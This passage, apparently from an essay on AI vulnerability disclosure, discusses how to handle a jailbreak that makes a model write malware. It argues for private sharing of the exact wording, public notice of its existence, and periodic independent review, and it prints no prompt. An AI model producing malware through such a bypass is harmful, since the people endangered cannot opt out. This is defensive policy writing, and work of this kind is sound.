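A bypass that makes a model write malware is different because the people it endangers may never have used the model and can't switch anything off, so m is close to zero. Publishing the exact wording would help attackers without helping victims protect themselves. The developer and other AI companies should receive the wording privately, since they can use it to test and improve their safeguards. The public can still learn that the bypass exists, which models it affects, how serious it is and whether the developer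 has responded. Customers and regulators need those facts, but not the prompt itself, to decide how far to trust the model.

This kind of secrecy won't last. If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding the bypass each month, there is a 92% chance that it will be found within two years. Before that happens, the developer can watch for people using the bypass, or help repair the software that attackers would use it against.

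Setting a publication date makes little sense when there is no fix to wait for, but keeping the report secret with no date would let a developer suppress it indefinitely. The VEP's yearly review is a useful model, though a year is too long for AI. Somebody independent of the developer could check, perhaps every three months, whether the bypass still works, whether it has already spread, and whether weaker models now offer the same help. If it has spread or weaker models offer the same help, there is little left to protect, and publishing the full details would let outside researchers work on a better defence.
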